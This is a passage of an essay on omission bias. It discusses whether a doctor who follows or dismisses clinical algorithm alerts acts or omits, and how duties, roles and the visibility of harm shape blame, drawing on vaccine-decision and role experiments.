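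Whether disregarding an alert is an omission depends partly on the software. If the order waits until the doctor dismisses the alert, dismissing it is an action by the tests of movement and absence, even if she does it dozens of times a day. If the warning appears in the margin while the order goes through, ignoring it is a failure to stop the order. In both cases, if the drug injures the patient, she prescribed it, even if she did nothing about the alert.

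Clicking may still feel like doing nothing, as pressing the space bar seemed to for Ritov and Baron's students, because it confirms an order the doctor has already chosen. Ritov and Baron also suggest that people may prefer inaction because it spares them decisions, since few could keep weighing every alternative against what they already have. This explanation fits a doctor who faces one alert after another better than it fits the students, who had to decide anyway.

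A high override rate wouldn't show which of these is happening. Suppose 5 alerts in 100 matter. A doctor who dismisses them all unread overrides 100%, and a doctor who reads each one and heeds the 5 important ones overrides 95%, but only the second doctor has decided anything about the alerts. Researchers could better distinguish the two kinds of doctor by measuring how long each alert stays on the screen, or by asking doctors a few minutes later what it warned about.

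One laboratory result may count against this argument. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment usually obeyed the false warnings, which they could have overridden. But they had no history of useless warnings to make overriding a habit. People may treat following advice as the default until its record gives them a reason to stop reading it.

That gives the omission view a reasonable answer. If everyone ignores the alerts, that is evidence that the alerts are bad, and if a hospital removed the trivial ones, doctors might again treat following the rest as the normal course. The answer works less well for blame, because a jury may not be swayed by a doctor's habits when the patient's record contains a warning that she dismissed. Still, jurors in the missed-bleed study became more lenient when they learned that half of the software's alarms were false, so explaining how often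 the alerts were wrong might help her.

### When the treatment itself does the harm

A physician follows advice to operate, and the patient suffers brain damage, either because the operation failed to stop an infection or because the operation itself caused the damage. If following advice is an omission, people should judge her about equally in the two cases, because she followed the same advice in both. A 1990 experiment by Ritov and Baron gives a reason to doubt that they would.

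It was one of the flu experiments in which students set the highest death rate they would accept from vaccinating their own child. Here the researchers changed only the way in which the vaccinated children would die. These are the averages for the 24 students who understood the task:

| How the vaccinated children would die | Highest acceptable deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| From side effects of the vaccine | 5.46 |
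| From flu that the vaccine caused | 5.17 |
| From flu that the vaccine failed to prevent | 7.13 |

The children in the last two rows die of the same disease, but the students accepted about two more deaths when the vaccine had merely failed. They hardly distinguished between the first two rows. So they cared whether the vaccine caused the death, but not much about what the child died of. In the failure case, they could also tell themselves that a child who died would have died anyway.

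People may therefore judge a physician whose operation didn't work less harshly than one whose operation caused harm, even if both followed the algorithm.

The students also became more reluctant to vaccinate in another version, in which 100 of every 10,000 children were susceptible to death from the vaccine but no test could identify them. The overall risk was the same, yet the average acceptable rate fell from 5.46 to 4.35. It fell to 3.21 when the researchers explained that the danger came from a chemical in some children's bodies. When the unknown group was susceptible to the flu instead, the average didn't change. Ritov and Baron suggest that this kind of uncertainty increases people's sense of responsibility for harm they cause, but not for harm they allow.

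An algorithm might produce the same effect. If it recommends a procedure but notes that a minority of patients, who can't be identified, react badly to it, following the recommendation may feel more like an action than it would without the note, even though the odds are the same.

How visible the harm will be also matters. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, found that people accepted less vaccine risk if the person deciding would learn how things turned out. In a factory scenario, people preferred changing the production process to leaving it alone when the outcome was unknown, but judged the change worse once the decision-maker learned that the other option would have turned out even better. A surgeon usually learns quickly that an operation has gone wrong, unlike a judge who has jailed a harmless defendant. Following an algorithm may feel passive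 for longer when nobody sees the people it harms.

The weakness in this evidence is that none of these students had an adviser. For them, not vaccinating was the obvious baseline, so deaths from side effects were additional deaths. A supporter of the omission view can predict that a strong official recommendation to vaccinate would make vaccination the baseline and narrow the gap between 5.46 and 7.13. Researchers could test this by adding a recommendation to the same questionnaire. Until they do, the data show that people mind direct harm more, but the claim that advice wouldn't change this rests only on argument.

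### A reason to think the advice is wrong

In the lung-clot case, the patient tells Dr Parker about bad experiences with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding. The software recommends the full dose because that dose worked best in stable and generally healthy patients. A patient with kidney disease and a history of bleeding isn't obviously in that group, and a doctor who notices this has a specific reason to doubt the advice.

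If the doctor follows it anyway and the patient bleeds, the defence that the recommendation was the normal course sounds weak. People judged harmful omissions more leniently when the person didn't know that he could affect the outcome, but this doctor knew about the choice and knew a reason to refuse. The doctor had to set that reason aside, which takes more of a decision than accepting advice one has no objection to. Following the recommendation would also be harder to justify afterwards, which should increase regret on Connolly and Zeelenberg's account.

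The nearest data measure confidence, which isn't the same as having a reason. Pálfi and colleagues asked the GPs for the narrowest range that they were almost certain contained the right figure, and GPs who gave narrower ranges moved less towards the algorithm. This result may be partly arithmetical, since a GP who starts with a high estimate probably gives a wide range and may have further to move.

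A defender's best reply is that the algorithm may have already accounted for the doctor's reason. The imaginary system in the lung-clot case adjusts its advice for patients at high risk of bleeding. If its inputs included the earlier bleeds in the record, a doctor who discounts the advice because of them is counting the same fact twice. But the software may never have received what the patient says about earlier treatment. So a doctor who disagrees can ask whether the algorithm could have had the information behind her doubt. If it could, her doubt is closer to general distrust, and the advice may remain the baseline. If it couldn't, she is the only one who can correct the advice, and most people would expect her to.

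### When the role carries a duty to act

The other five conditions concern whether advice becomes the baseline. A duty to act raises a different problem. Calling something an omission helps the physician only if people judge omissions more leniently, and they may not do so for people with certain duties.

In *Do no harm*, Baron (1996) writes that he expects his own doctor to look at his blood-test results before filing them, but wouldn't expect another doctor who saw them lying on a table to warn him of a problem. His own doctor has in effect made him a promise by agreeing to be his doctor. Baron can sue that doctor for failing to warn him, though the failure is plainly an omission.

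In *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) tested the effect of roles in three experiments. Their stories varied how close two people were, such as friends or strangers, and whether one was the other's superior or equal. One person then harmed the other, either by an act, such as lying, or by a matching omission, such as deliberately withholding the truth. People judged the acts to be worse overall, but the difference was greater when the role carried little responsibility. On *Moral Psychology*, a page summarising his research, Haidt says that the difference disappears when the role requires someone to look after the other person's interests. In the published abstract, Haidt and Baron claim only that it is smaller, which is safer to rely on.

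In one of the stories, someone selling a car doesn't mention a possible fault. People judged this more harshly when the buyer was a friend than when the buyer was a stranger, but they judged an outright lie almost equally harshly in both cases. The seller's duty to a friend therefore narrowed the gap between lying and staying silent by making the silence seem worse.

In an invented example, people rate a seller's harmful lie 8 out of 10 for badness whether the buyer is a stranger or a friend, but rate silence 5 towards a stranger and 8 towards a friend. If a lawyer persuades them that the lie was a form of silence, the rating falls to 5 when the buyer is a stranger and stays at 8 when the buyer is a friend. A patient's physician is more like the friend's seller. If people think she had to protect her patient, persuading them that her signature only let the algorithm's recommendation stand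 won't make them judge her less harshly. In the earlier notation, *a* is zero for her.

If Ritov and Baron were right in 1990 that people favour action when the decision-maker is in a position of responsibility, a physician who convinced others that she had been passive might even be judged more harshly than one who admitted that she had acted. But they make the claim in a single sentence, based on an unpublished 1989 manuscript about compensation for misfortune, and their paper reports no experiment or figures to support it.

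However, other results in the same paper suggest that being responsible for someone doesn't reliably abolish omission bias. Students who imagined themselves as parents were about as reluctant to vaccinate as students considering a law for all children, even though parents are clearly responsible for their children. Students who took the physician's part in the brain-infection problem also favoured doing nothing. Abolishing the bias may require a more specific duty, such as the duty to read a patient's test results.

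Such duties also vary between cultures. Baron describes a study in which Indian students were more likely than American ones to say that a person must donate bone marrow, even to a stranger on the other side of the world. The Americans felt the obligation much more strongly when the patient was a cousin. Whether people blame a physician less for a harmful omission than for an equally harmful action might therefore depend on the country.

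A person can also acquire a duty through earlier conduct. Baron reports that the share of people who show omission bias ranges from zero to over 90%, depending on the story. The zero comes from unpublished data about someone who plans a crime with another person and then fails to prevent it. By switching on automatic booking in January, the physician likewise helped to start the process she failed to stop in June, though she did nothing criminal.

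A person's role can affect blame more than whether they made the decision. In an experiment by Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, 209 online participants read about a company that saves money with a cheap spare part that may raise or lower its emissions. A manager and a technician discuss the part, and one of them makes the final decision. When emissions rose, participants blamed the manager more than the technician whoever had decided, and they blamed the manager about as much when the technician decided as when he did. When the technician decided, participants judged the two about equally responsible for causing the harm, so they didn't blame the manager more simply because they thought he had caused more of it.

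This is bad news for a senior physician who hopes the decision will seem to belong to the software, since the manager gained nothing by leaving it to someone else. It may be better news for a newly qualified doctor whose hospital tells her to use the system, because she resembles the technician and the hospital's management resembles the manager. The comparison is loose. The manager was hardly a bystander, since he took part in the discussion and cared only about costs, and the technician was a person whom participants could blame.

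Someone who still favours the omission view can say that a smaller reduction in blame is still a reduction, and that a physician might privately feel less responsible even if no jury would agree. The role experiments can't rule out that private feeling, because their participants judged other people and never said how responsible they would have felt themselves.
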